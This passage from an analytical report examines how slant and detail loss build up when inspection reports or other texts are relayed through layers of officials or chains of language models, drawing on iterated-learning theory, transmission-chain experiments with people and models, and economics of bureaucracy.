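*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) gives a formula for two categories. Let $p$ be the probability that a restricted conclusion becomes broad in one layer, and $r$ the probability that a broad one becomes restricted. The share of broad conclusions then approaches $p/(p+r)$, and its distance from that value is multiplied by $1-p-r$ at each layer. This is the same recurrence applied to the share, with $b = p$ and $s = 1-p-r$. Because $p$ and $r$ can't be negative, $s$ can't exceed 1 here either, so runaway growth needs layers whose behaviour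 changes as the slant grows.

The rates for medical abstracts given earlier provide real values: $p$ = 0.6 and $r$ = 0.15 for ChatGPT-4o, and $p$ = 0.175 and $r$ = 0.15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Starting from the 20 per cent of abstracts that were already broad, the formula gives these shares of broad conclusions:

| Model | Source | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
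| ChatGPT-4o | 20% | 65% | 76% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% | 31% | 38% | 47% | 51% | 54% |

ChatGPT-4o produces three-quarters of its total drift in the first layer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produces only a third of its total there, so a single-layer test understates its drift much more, although its final drift is still smaller. Only the first-layer results are measured. Results for later layers are projected on the assumption that a model treats another model's summary as it treats an abstract.

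A chain's starting point stops affecting its later states only if the chain can get from any category to any other and doesn't run in a fixed cycle. Griffiths and Kalish use the word "sink" for a state that a chain enters and never leaves, such as the loss of a fact. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* warns that neither condition is guaranteed for language models. In its example of a cycle, Qwen2.5-7B, set to choose the most likely word each time, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". If the layers use different models or instructions, each layer needs its own matrix, and the overall result is the product of these matrices.

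### Chains of Bayesian learners

Matrices show that a chain may settle, but they don't explain why it settles where it does. Griffiths and Kalish offered an explanation, originally for how languages change as each generation learns from the last. Each learner sees data from the previous learner, forms a hypothesis about what produced them, and generates new data from that hypothesis. The learners are Bayesian, meaning that they begin with a prior, the probability they give each hypothesis before seeing any data, and update it by Bayes' rule:

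$$P(h\mid d)=\frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}.$$

The result, $P(h\mid d)$, is the posterior. If each learner picks a hypothesis at random with its posterior probability, the chain converges to the prior. To see why, suppose the hypotheses in one generation already follow the prior, so that data $d$ appear with probability $P(d)$. The probability that the next learner picks $h$ is then

$$\sum_d P(h\mid d)\,P(d)=\sum_d P(d\mid h)\,P(h)=P(h),$$

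because the probabilities of all possible data under $h$ add up to 1. The prior reproduces itself, and under the conditions above every chain ends there. The original data enter the chain only once, whereas the prior influences every step.

In the inspectorate's case, the hypothesis would be how well a home is run and the data would be a summary. If a model's prior were that 80 per cent of homes are well run, after enough layers 80 per cent of the notes would describe a home as well run, regardless of what the inspectors found. If 80 per cent of homes really were well run, the notes would have no overall slant, but they still wouldn't help anyone decide which home to visit.

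The proof assumes that all learners have the same prior, use the same method, know how hypotheses generate data, and see only the previous learner's output. How quickly the learners converge to the prior depends on how clearly the data distinguish the hypotheses. In Griffiths and Kalish's two-language example, ambiguous or noisy data speed up convergence, and if the data are never ambiguous or noisy, every later learner keeps the first learner's language. A field report that includes counts should therefore drift toward the prior more slowly than one that says "largely in order".

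The outcome changes if learners always choose the most probable hypothesis. In a version of the same example, the prior favours one language by 60 to 40, the languages agree on half of all cases, and 5 per cent of the data are errors. Learners who pick at random end up with the favoured language 60 per cent of the time. Learners who pick the most probable language end up with it about 95 per cent of the time, and the same holds for any prior between 50 and 95 per cent. These learners may be the better comparison for an office that runs its model at a low temperature to get consistent output.

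*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies this second version to language models. They argue that a model that continues from examples in its prompt behaves as if it first picked the most likely rule behind them, so a long enough chain should converge on a single rule with a high prior probability. To test this, they had models infer which of five objects switched on a light, write new examples from the inferred rule, and pass only those examples to the next generation. Over the generations, the models' probabilities concentrated on fewer and fewer of the 243 possible rules.

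The researchers then introduced a bias by naming one object "screen" and adding a sentence to the prompt about turning the screen off after the experiment. This made rules with "screen: off" more likely from the start. When the examples gave little evidence against those rules, the chain adopted them almost completely under five of the six versions of the prompt, but stronger evidence limited the bias.

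Ren and colleagues also tried checking each generation's rule against the original examples. When an external program did the checking, the final rule from an older version of GPT-3.5 fitted 7.7 of the 8 original examples on average, compared with 4.8 without the check. The other three models improved too. But the share of chains that ended with "screen: off" stayed the same or rose in all four models, because the original examples were compatible with it. The researchers wanted that outcome in this test, but for a ministry it is a warning, because checking summaries against the source removes errors and leaves any slant that the source doesn't contradict.

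These models are old, and they inferred a rule from examples instead of summarizing. Something similar occurs when models train on each other's text instead of reading it in a prompt. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports that passing on 50,000 passages per generation slowed the growth of biases but didn't stop it, and that one property of the language changed direction along the way.

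### Do language models have priors?

People seem to behave roughly as the theory predicts. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) found that when people learned mathematical functions from one another in a chain, the results converged on the learners' own biases. Researchers disagree about whether language models behave the same way.

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran chains of 12 steps with GPT-4. In one task, they told the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random from below the predicted lifespan and asked again. The answers settled into a distribution that resembled human expectations. By their estimate, four of the nine tasks converged within six steps and the slowest took 11.

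One of those tasks was guessing a coin's bias from ten tosses, and GPT-4's chains ended up at almost all heads or almost all tails. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, point out that this needn't reflect a prior belief about coins, even though an observer would infer one. A model might just repeat the proportion it sees. If it sees seven heads in ten, it predicts 70 per cent heads, and the experimenter generates the next ten tosses with that bias. The average across chains stays the same, but any chain that happens to reach all heads or all tails stays there. Of the chains that start at seven heads, 70 per cent finish at all heads and 30 per cent at all tails.

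Cui and Yu test for a true prior by varying the starting value, since a true prior should produce the same outcome from any start. On the coin task, GPT-4o mini failed, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B passed. Every model passed on the lifespan task. Because the result depends on the model and the task, we can't assume whether summaries would pass.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) directly tests whether models follow Bayes' rule. It considers a drug trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. A model could predict the next patient's result immediately, or first invent results for some of the missing patients and then predict. Invented results add no information, so the two predictions should agree on average. For models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, they agreed over short runs of invented data but drifted apart over longer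 ones in some tests, so Falck and colleagues concluded that the models weren't Bayesian. By contrast, when Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, its probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. In both experiments the model could see all its earlier output, unlike a layer that receives only one summary.

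*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Atkinson, 2025) found that larger and more capable models update more consistently with Bayes' rule. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports that models generally violate the rule when they answer directly, but calculate posteriors correctly when they can reason at length and run code. A model asked for a 40-word summary hasn't been asked to do that calculation. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that the proof linking learning from a prompt to Bayesian inference covers an ideal predictor under specific assumptions, not any prompt in ordinary language, so the proof doesn't establish that models follow the rule when they summarize.

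This dispute has limited importance for a chain of summaries, because a chain can settle without any Bayesian learner in it, as the invented matrix did. The Bayesian account adds a claim about where the chain settles. If that claim is wrong, an office can still measure the drift, but it can't predict the endpoint by prompting the model to state its beliefs.

### Predictions for three to six layers

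The accounts differ most clearly on what happens when a gloomy report and a cheerful one go through identical layers. In the linear model, each layer multiplies the gap between their tones by *s*, whatever *b* is.

| Account | From layer 3 to layer 6 | Gap between the two reports |
|---|---|---|
| Pull towards a fixed tone, *s* = 0.8 | Slant grows by half, more slowly each time | Falls to 51%, then 26%, of its original size |
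| Constant push, *s* = 1 | Slant doubles | Stays the same |
| Exaggeration, *s* = 1.2 | Slant nearly triples | Grows to 1.7, then 3.0, times its original size |
| Claims survive at 0.9 and 0.8 | Favourable share rises from 59% to 67% | The ratio between their balances stays the same |
| Bayesian learners who pick at random | The mix of texts approaches the prior | Shrinks, faster if the summaries are vague |
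| Learners who pick the likeliest reading | Most texts adopt the favoured reading | Shrinks, unless the evidence is strong |
| Repeating observed proportions | The average stays put while single texts spread out | Stays the same on average |

A real chain could combine several of these, such as a pull towards neutral wording and a steady loss of unfavourable claims. It will also often stop before reaching its fixed point. With *s* = 0.8, six layers cover 74 per cent of the distance to that point, while with *s* = 0.25, the value implied by ChatGPT-4o's rates, two layers cover 94 per cent.

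## How people change reports that they pass on or pass up

Psychologists passed texts along chains of people decades before language models existed, and their results are a first test of the predictions above. Their participants had nothing to gain from slanting a text, but officials who report to a superior often do have something to gain. Economists and political scientists have studied such officials, mostly separately from the psychologists' research.

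### Bartlett's serial reproduction

In *Remembering* (1932), the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied how the changes that many people make to a text combine. In his method, serial reproduction, one person reads a text and writes it out from memory. The next person reads only that version and does the same, and so on. His best-known text is "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story with many details that made little sense to his English participants.

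The stories became much shorter, and unfamiliar details disappeared or turned into familiar ones, as when canoes became boats. Names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few reproductions, and some opinions and conclusions were reversed. Bartlett's participants were still often satisfied with their versions and thought they had left out only minor points, so asking each official whether their own summary is fair would be a poor check.

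Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that neither Bartlett's results nor his theory shows that memory is always unreliable, although textbooks often credit him with showing this. He chose folk tales partly because he expected them to change a lot, and he admitted that the experiment encouraged people to shorten them. One woman still remembered two proper names from one of the tales ten years later. According to his theory, people fit new material into schemas, organized patterns built from past experience. Material that doesn't match a schema but can be made to fit will change, while the rest should last fairly well.

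If the theory is right, the routine parts of an inspection report should survive being passed on among officials who read such reports every week, while an oddity such as the faulty call-bell panel may not. Bartlett also expected texts to approach a stable form after many retellings, like the attractors described earlier. He thought people rebuild a text to justify the impression it left on them, so an impression could remain after the facts behind it are lost. But he didn't score the direction of the changes, so we can't tell from his chains whether slant compounds.

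### Messages about risk

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, measured slant as well as information loss. They ran 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety is disputed, and then discussed it with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on. The researchers identified 61 units of information in the conversations. Separately, two coders labelled each sentence from the better-informed speaker as positive, negative or neutral about triclosan.

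Most of the content disappeared. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 units of information, of which 13 reached the next conversation and three reached the last, all of them distorted. Losses were heaviest over the first two steps. After that, about 20 per cent of the remaining units were lost at each step, a claim survival of 0.8. The chains also became less alike. On average, 53 per cent of one chain's units were missing from another's in the first conversation, and 87 per cent were missing by the tenth. One chain ended up focusing on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding.

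Negative statements lasted longer than positive ones. Curves that the researchers fitted to the counts suggest that the tenth conversation had about 11 per cent as many positive statements as the first but 24 per cent as many negative ones, so the ratio of negative to positive statements more than doubled. Most of this increase happened early. The second speaker raised the ratio by about 27 per cent, and the tenth by only about 4 per cent. These step-by-step figures are rough, because this type of curve makes some slowing inevitable. The figures also leave out any slant that the first reader added to the articles, because the comparison starts with the first conversation.

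Most participants made the message more alarming, but some made it more reassuring and others left the balance unchanged. People who thought triclosan was riskier tended to drop more of the positive statements, though the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners shifted their views about 45 per cent of the way towards the balance of the message they heard. They were fairly worried beforehand, rating the risk of chemicals in food and cosmetics at an average of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. So the messages drifted towards what participants already believed, as the Bayesian account would predict. In a chain of people who trusted chemicals, the messages might have become more reassuring instead.

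Moussaïd and colleagues also simulated much longer chains. Each simulated person moves part of the way towards the view in the message, then adds statements that agree with their new opinion and drops some that don't. After 50 steps, nearly every message was strongly positive or strongly negative. Even a neutral message in a neutral population could end up at either extreme, because the chain amplified small random changes. Much of this result follows from the rule for changing the message. A speaker whose opinion exactly matches the message still pushes it further in the same direction, which is the exaggeration case (*s* above 1) from the previous section. The ten-person chains don't show that real people would keep doing this for 50 steps.

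In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave the first person in each of 14 chains four documents with 21 positive and 21 negative statements. That person wrote a message for the next, and each later person read the previous message and wrote a new one. Seven chains dealt with nuclear energy, which people tend to dread, and seven with food additives, which they fear less.

Messages in the nuclear chains became significantly more negative as they were passed on, and 74 per cent of all the statements in them were negative. The food-additive messages were 65 per cent negative on average, compared with 50 per cent in the documents, but position in the chain had no significant effect. The slant therefore seems to have compounded in the nuclear chains, but to have appeared early and persisted in the additive chains. However, the difference between the two trends wasn't significant, so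 the experiment doesn't establish that the topics behave differently.

The negativity of the message a person received was the best predictor of the negativity of the message they wrote, with a regression coefficient of 0.565. If we treat that as the carry-over *s*, a chain covers about 90 per cent of the distance to its fixed point in four steps. That fits the finding that messages from the fifth person onwards were more negative than those from the first four. Random variation in the messages could make the coefficient too low, so chains may approach the fixed point more slowly than this. People who knew more about the topic wrote less negative messages, but their knowledge didn't significantly weaken the influence of the message they had received.

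Jagiello and Hills split every chain into two branches at the sixth position. In one branch, the sixth person read only the fifth person's message; in the other, they also read the original documents. Access to the documents cut the share of distorted statements from 61 to 20 per cent and brought in many new statements. But in the nuclear chains, even with the documents, the sixth person's message remained more negative than the first person's and didn't differ significantly from the message in the other branch. With only seven nuclear chains, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement. Still, the result resembles that of Ren and colleagues, who found that checking a model's rules against the original examples removed errors but left the bias. A reader who has already absorbed an alarming message can find support for it in a balanced source.

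### Retellings that lose the facts and keep the effect

Not every chain drifts in one direction. Breithaupt, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game*, studied how surprising a story remains when people retell it. They wrote three short stories, each with seven endings that ranged from predictable to very surprising. In one ending, the main character wears a superhero costume. Participants retold the stories in 285 chains of three people, with instructions that didn't mention surprise. Other participants rated how surprising the original and retold versions were on a scale from 0 to 7.

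By the third retelling, the texts were more than 77 per cent shorter and kept only 23.5 per cent of the details the researchers tracked. About 31 per cent of the texts no longer contained any trace of the event that made the ending more or less surprising. Yet surprise ratings for the third retellings still correlated closely with those for the original stories, at 0.69, 0.86 and 0.93 for the three stories. The average rating may have fallen by about a third of a point at the first retelling, though the drop was too small for the analysis to confirm. It didn't change after that.

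Some of the surprise seemed to remain even in retellings that had dropped the event completely. Their correlations with the original were 0.46, 0.15 and 0.43, although there were only 24 to 35 such retellings per story. Perhaps the first reteller reacted to the ending and chose other details or a tone to match, and later retellers followed that example. If summaries work the same way, a minister's note could still be worrying after the reason for worry has been left out.

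The stories lost content, but the quality the researchers scored hardly drifted. The risk experiments did find drift, perhaps because their participants already had opinions about chemicals and nuclear power, whereas few people have a prior stake in how surprising a story should be. The stories were also retold only three times, and a slow drift might need more retellings. In both kinds of experiment, the first person to condense the text did the most damage to its content. Breithaupt and colleagues' stories lost 55 per cent of their length in the first retelling.

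### When the evidence stays behind

Hierarchies can distort reports even when everyone in them is honest. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for drawing a conclusion from evidence and passing on the conclusion without the evidence. An inspector who has seen 40 medication records can judge how far to trust the phrase "largely in order", but a director who receives only the phrase can't, and has to accept the inspector's judgement or ask for the records. March and Simon noted that this gives influence to whoever first turns the evidence into a conclusion, because everyone above treats that conclusion as a fact.

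The economist Gordon Tullock, in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), compared large organisations to the children's game of whispering down the lane. *Inside Leviathan*, an Econlib essay on his work, quotes his claim that error "would increase exponentially" with the number of people in the chain, and that complex messages fare worse. Error would accelerate only if each mistake caused further mistakes. If each person garbles a tenth of what is still correct, the correct share falls exponentially, to 90, 81, 73 and 66 per cent over four people, but the error grows by less each time, from 10 to 19, 27 and 34 per cent. If the garbling is random, it also adds no slant on average.

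Each added layer also makes it harder to go back to the source. Econlib's *Bureaucratic Information Gathering* gives the example of a marketing executive who gets expert advice through a manager. To clear up a misunderstanding, the executive has to send a question down through the same formal structure and wait for the answer to come back up. But the commentary points out that a large organisation can gather far more information than one person, so the loss may be worth accepting.

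### When the messenger has a stake

Officials have a reason to look good because their superiors influence promotions. In *Inside Bureaucracy*, the economist Anthony Downs (1967) argued that all officials tend to exaggerate information that reflects well on them and play down information that reveals their shortcomings. He also expected them to favour policies that serve their own interests. Officials can slant a report without lying, since choosing what to include is already part of their job.

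Downs showed how little would reach the top even without such motives. Suppose a bureau has seven levels and the official at each one passes on half of the information received. A report from the lowest level goes through six such cuts, so the official at the top gets

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 = \tfrac{1}{64},$$

or about 1.6 per cent of what the bureau collected. That is still a lot in absolute terms. If each superior had four subordinates, there would be 4,096 people at the bottom, and the top official would receive 64 times as much as any one of them had gathered.

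These cuts remove good and bad news equally, so they add no slant. If there were equal amounts of each to begin with, but each official passed on 55 per cent of the good news and 45 per cent of the bad, the top official would still get about 1.8 per cent of the total, but 77 per cent of what he or she received would be good news.

The economist Oliver Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used the same multiplication to explain why firms don't grow forever. He cited one of Bartlett's chains, in which a drawing of an owl turned into a cat as people copied each other's copies. In his model, each level achieves only a fraction $\alpha$ of what the level above intends. If every superior has $m$ subordinates and there are $n$ levels, the firm has $m^{n-1}$ workers at the bottom, and its output is proportional to

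$$(\alpha m)^{n-1}.$$

Without control loss, $\alpha$ would be 1 and output would grow in proportion to the number of workers. With $\alpha$ = 0.9, each worker in a five-level firm contributes only 66 per cent as much to the top manager's goals as they would without control loss, and in a seven-level firm only 53 per cent. At some point, adding another level costs the firm more than it gains.

Williamson's $\alpha$ describes how much is lost but not what replaces it. If middle managers fill the gap with their own preferences, $\alpha$ becomes a carry-over and those preferences act as an attractor. With $\alpha$ = 0.9, four layers move a report 34 per cent of the way towards those preferences. A constant $\alpha$ is a simplification, and *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* used the model to simulate hierarchies of 3 to 11 levels, including some in which control deteriorates from level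 to level.

The motives Downs describes would usually make reports more reassuring, because problems in an official's area reflect badly on that official. In the risk experiments, by contrast, people with no stake in triclosan or nuclear power passed on warnings more readily than reassurances. An official responsible for care homes may pass on reassurances more readily. In a real ministry, the direction of the slant could differ from one layer to the next. An inspector might stress dangers to show that inspections matter, and the regional director might then tone them down.

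### Evidence from organisations

Laboratory studies support part of this account. In *Information Filtration in Organizations*, Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts (1974) had participants decide which information to pass to others in an organisation. People sending information upwards favoured items that reflected well on them, and they filtered more when they trusted the recipient less. The participants were only playing subordinates and didn't depend on a superior for a promotion, so the effect could be stronger or weaker in real offices.

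The expected reader may affect a report before anyone writes it. Manis (1974) describes two earlier experiments in which people heard a message and expected to speak to an audience with known views. A week later, they remembered the points that supported the audience's position better than those that opposed it. Manis suspected the design had encouraged this, because participants believed they might have to use the arguments in a speech competition. Even so, an official who knows what the minister hopes to hear might forget the awkward facts without deciding to leave them out.

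The best field evidence comes from Pan and Chen's *Concealing Corruption* (2018), which used internal communications between a Chinese agency that monitored online complaints and the senior officials it reported to. Because the complaints were public, Pan and Chen could compare them with the agency's reports. The reports tended to conceal accusations of corruption when these implicated lower-level officials or people connected to them through patronage. Mostly, the reports omitted the wrongdoing without falsifying anything. Checking the accuracy of each statement would have missed these omissions, as it would miss the difference between the two Ashgrove summaries.

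An authoritarian government gives officials unusually strong reasons to hide bad news, so the amount of concealment may not carry over to other systems. There is less evidence from ordinary companies. As late as 2015, Reitzig and Maciejovsky wrote in *Corporate Hierarchy and Vertical Information Flow Inside the Firm* that little was known about how hierarchy affects managers' willingness to pass information upwards. No study here measured the same report at every level of a real hierarchy, which would be needed to show that an organisation's slant compounds.

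### Downs's remedies

Downs thought that superiors could limit the distortion, and his methods apply to chains of AI summaries too, though not equally well.

A superior who knows that a subordinate always exaggerates can discount the subordinate's reports. If the field team makes every home sound two points better than it is, the director can subtract two points. This keeps a constant bias from building up, and many senior officials can do it because they once held the jobs below them. But it fails if the director misjudges the bias, or if the team learns to add four points because it expects to lose two. It also can't restore omitted facts, such as the one about the fire door. A model's reports might be easier to discount than a person's, since repeated runs make similar choices about what to keep. But the model's bias can change direction with the material, as it did between interviews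 and product reviews, so one fixed correction won't suit every report.

Overlapping channels let the superior compare accounts. If two offices with different interests report on the same homes, or the press and residents' families can speak directly to the department, one source can reveal what another left out. This works only if the channels don't share a bias. Two offices that use the same model and prompt could agree and both omit the fire door.

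Another remedy is to skip layers, by removing some or by having the minister occasionally speak to an inspector. Such contacts may work better if nobody can predict them. In a theoretical model of supervision, Calvo and Wellisz showed that control loss needn't limit a firm's size if employees can't tell when someone is monitoring them. Judging by the nuclear chains, though, a minister who reads an alarming note before the inspection report may correct the facts but remain alarmed. Reading the report first might avoid this, but Jagiello and Hills didn't test that order.

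Downs also recommended messages that nobody along the way can condense or expand, such as figures with fixed definitions. "Four of 40 medication records lacked a signature" could go to the minister unchanged. Numbers rarely survived in Bartlett's chains because people had to remember them, but an official can copy the figure. *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* offers some indirect support, though it studied management styles and not reports. In questionnaires from 2,363 people in 215 departments, managers' use of measured results to control their staff passed through three levels with relatively little loss. Direct supervision of how people work showed almost no consistency between levels, which the paper explained by saying that supervision depends on local conditions.

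Fixed figures take up space that other findings need, and they don't show why a record lacked a signature. Someone must also decide which figures to protect, and an official who wanted to hide the finding about the fire door could choose the medication records instead.

### Would a model without a career distort less?

If career interests cause most of the distortion in a hierarchy, replacing some officials with a language model should make reports more accurate, because a model has no promotion to seek or patron to protect. This argument is strongest where officials would otherwise summarize complaints about themselves or their allies, as in Pan and Chen's study. A model would have had no personal reason to omit the names.

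Using a model that has no career to protect would remove one cause of slant but leave others in place. Moussaïd and colleagues paid every participant a flat 15 euros, whatever they said about triclosan, and the messages still became more negative. Breithaupt and colleagues' participants lost three-quarters of the details even though they had nothing at stake. Uncertainty absorption can also happen without a motive.

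Models also have their own tendencies, such as broadening the conclusions of medical studies. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training on human ratings causes this broadening. If so, the process is a little like a subordinate learning what pleases the boss, although the resulting tendency doesn't depend on who will read the summary.

A small slant could matter more if every layer adds it in the same direction. The people in the triclosan chains pushed in different directions, so some of their changes offset others. If four officials move a neutral report by +2, −1, +2 and −1 points, and every layer keeps the slant it receives, the report ends up at +2. Four layers of a model that adds +1 each time would take it to +4, even though the model's changes are smaller on average. This advantage of human chains disappears if every official wants good news, which is what Downs expected. Whether a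 model improves a particular hierarchy therefore depends on how similar the officials' interests are.

Officials still have career reasons to slant a report when a model writes it. They choose the prompt and the documents, and they can rerun the model if they dislike the result. When a director asks for a summary that "highlights progress", the director's preference shapes the summary but no longer looks like the director's own.

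People may also change what they report when a machine carries the message. An inspector might be franker with a model than with a manager who could react badly, or more guarded because the software keeps every word. There is little evidence on which is more common. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, held six workshops in which 23 managers and workers imagined workplaces with AI copies of managers. Participants thought the copies could carry information between levels of an organisation, but worried about weaker trust and less informal contact. Informal contact is one way news skips a layer, so losing it would weaken one of Downs's remedies. But these reactions to fictional scenarios don't show how people would behave.

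Sinchaisri and Wang (2026), in *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams*, worked out the incentives in a mathematical model. Two regional managers each know whether local conditions call for more or less activity. Each also privately wants a stronger or weaker response than headquarters does. An AI assistant announces the headquarters forecast, forwards both managers' reports unchanged, and leaves each manager to choose an action. Manager $i$ tries to minimize

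$$(1-\gamma)(a_i-D_i)^2+\gamma(a_i-a_j)^2,$$

where $a_i$ is the manager's action, $D_i$ is the action that manager would prefer, $a_j$ is the other manager's action, and $\gamma$ is the importance of acting alike.

Because the managers want their actions to match, each can gain by misleading the other. If the forecast calls for a large enough response, a manager with moderate preferences does better by claiming to want a strong response, because the claim moves the other manager's action in a direction that suits the first. The managers' stated preferences then become unreliable, though they may still report local conditions honestly. The assistant forwards their messages unchanged, but it can't recover what they chose not to tell it. A human who forwarded the same messages under the same rules would get the same result.

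In this model, a more precise forecast can make the reports less informative, so headquarters sometimes does better by keeping it vague. Waiting to release the forecast until the managers have reported can also allow honest reports about local conditions that an earlier release would have prevented. Unlike the managers, inspectors don't have to match each other's actions, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a ministry. But an inspectorate could still collect its field reports before telling anyone what the minister expects to find.

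## What happens to a text relayed through a chain of AI models

Researchers can run the psychologists' experiments on language models by replacing each participant with a fresh copy of a model. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) were among the first to do so, in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*. They asked ChatGPT for a shorter summary of the material from five earlier experiments with people, then gave it that summary with the same request, and repeated this once more.

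ChatGPT kept more of the negative details than the positive ones, by about 12 percentage points on average. In reports on new products, it kept warnings of danger more often than other statements, by about 52 points. It also usually resolved ambiguous details negatively, such as whether a man in one story who takes an old woman's bag is helping or robbing her. The people in the original experiments had shown the same preferences.

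Most of the change came in the first summary. The next two changed the stories little, although the prompt asked for a shorter text each time, so the slant seems to have appeared early and persisted. The analysis averaged over the three steps and didn't test whether the gap between negative and positive details widened. The model dates from January 2023, and each experiment had only five chains.

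### Fifty rounds of rewriting

Perez and colleagues ran much longer chains with six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Llama 3 and two models from the French company Mistral. They started from 20 human-written texts (ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments) that varied widely in tone, toxicity, difficulty and length. The models had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write something new inspired by it, or continue it. Every combination of model, text and task was repeated five times, which gave 1,800 chains of 50 steps each.

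To look for attractors, the researchers compared each text's score at the end of the chain, $y_{50}$, with its score at the start, $y_0$, and fitted a straight line:

$$y_{50} = I + s\,y_0.$$

The slope $s$ is the carry-over of all 50 steps together, and $I$ is the final score of a text that started at zero. If every further 50 steps had the same effect, the scores would approach the fixed point of this line, which is the attractor's position:

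$$y^* = \frac{I}{1-s}.$$

The attractor's strength is $1-s$. At a strength of 1, every text ends at the same value, and at 0, the differences between texts remain in full.

Suppose $I$ = 0.1 and the slope $s$ = 0.8 for positivity, which runs from −1 to +1. The attractor is then at 0.5, with a strength of 0.2. A gloomy report that starts at −0.6 ends at −0.38, while a cheerful one hardly moves, from 0.6 to 0.58. When attraction is weak, the attractor's position is unreliable because a small change in slope can move it a long way. If the slope were 0.9, the attractor would move to 1, the end of the scale.

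The lines implied convergence for all 72 combinations of model, task and property, so on average no chain exaggerated what it received. However, a straight line may not show when scores split into groups, and in the less constrained tasks, the positivity scores of texts from both Llama 3 models formed two separate clusters.

The strength of attraction depended on how much freedom the instruction gave. Attraction was weakest for rephrasing, where it was 0.04 to 0.24 lower than for taking inspiration and 0.22 to 0.42 lower than for continuing (95 per cent intervals, across all models and properties). This fits the earlier finding that rephrasing left positivity largely unchanged.

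This is evidence against strong compounding. A constant push of 0.05 per layer, the value used in the earlier tables, would take a neutral text to the end of the positivity scale in 20 layers, and nothing like that happened. Even a fairly strong attractor would have little effect in a short chain if its pull were equal at every step. A strength of 0.5 over 50 steps corresponds to a carry-over of about 0.986 per step, so four layers would close only 5 per cent of the gap between two reports.

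The positivity score rates only whether the words in a text are positive or negative, though, so it might not change if a summary mentioned a clean kitchen instead of a faulty fire door, both in neutral words. One of the starting texts was an angry message to a former friend, full of quotations that supported the writer's complaint. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, the complaints about a false accusation and disrespect for the writer's service in Vietnam remained, but all the quotations were gone. After 50 rounds of continuation instead of rephrasing, the message had become a tribute to a dead friend.

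Summarizing probably gives a model more freedom than rephrasing but less than taking inspiration, because the model must keep to the source but can choose what to drop. In a test with Llama 3, Perez and colleagues varied the permitted changes from "very minor" to "radical", and more freedom produced stronger attractors for every property except length. When they alternated two models in one chain, the attractor often lay between those of the separate models, but not always, so a department that uses different models at different levels can't rely on an average of their test results.

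### Passing on the important parts

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used an instruction closer to that of a briefing chain. Each copy of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash received a text and had to share its important parts with the next copy. The researchers ran 100 chains of 100 steps for each text.

One source was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries for $4.7 million. Of the 26 details that the researchers tracked, an average of 8.8 remained at the end, in a text of about 50 words. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, after which the number hardly changed. Some types of detail disappeared much faster than others:

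| Type of detail | Steps until half were gone | Share left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Places, organisations, sums of money, quantities | More than 100 | Half or more |
| Vote counts, dates, people's names | 7 to 57 | A quarter to a half |
| Percentages, quotes, claims, hedges, durations | 1 to 3 | Less than a quarter |

After a single step, half of the hedges, such as the statement that the budget was "likely" to increase, and half of the claims made by people in the article were gone. The bottom row contains 12 of the 26 details, so by the third step an average of at least six details had disappeared, about a third of the chain's total loss. A ministry with four layers would therefore see much of this effect.

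Ghafouri and Ferrara didn't score these texts for slant, but the pattern of loss suggests a slant in favor of the library renovation. Of the 12 fragile details, seven count against the renovation, including a councilman's warning about cost overruns, the share of residents opposed and the mayor's concern about other priorities. Three support it. The most durable details mostly describe the plan itself, such as its location and its cost. Even without any bias about libraries, a model that kept concrete facts more often than quotes and qualifications would make the plan look less controversial. Official reports may also present a decision in figures and the doubts about it in words.

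### Viewpoints that compete for space

In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara relayed texts with four arguments each, about either new apartment buildings or a controversial speaker at a university. Each side had a strong argument, which most people find relevant and think of readily, and a weak one. After 100 steps, the texts still contained 25 per cent of the key phrases from the strong arguments and 14 per cent of those from the weak ones.

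The difference was much smaller when each argument was relayed alone. The environmental case for apartments kept 34 per cent of its phrases alone but only 14 per cent alongside the other three arguments. The free-speech argument for hosting the speaker kept 18 per cent alone and 27 per cent alongside the others. A model with only one argument to pass on doesn't have to divide the space among competing arguments. Across all eight arguments, however, the difference between competition's effect on weak arguments and its effect on strong ones wasn't statistically significant.

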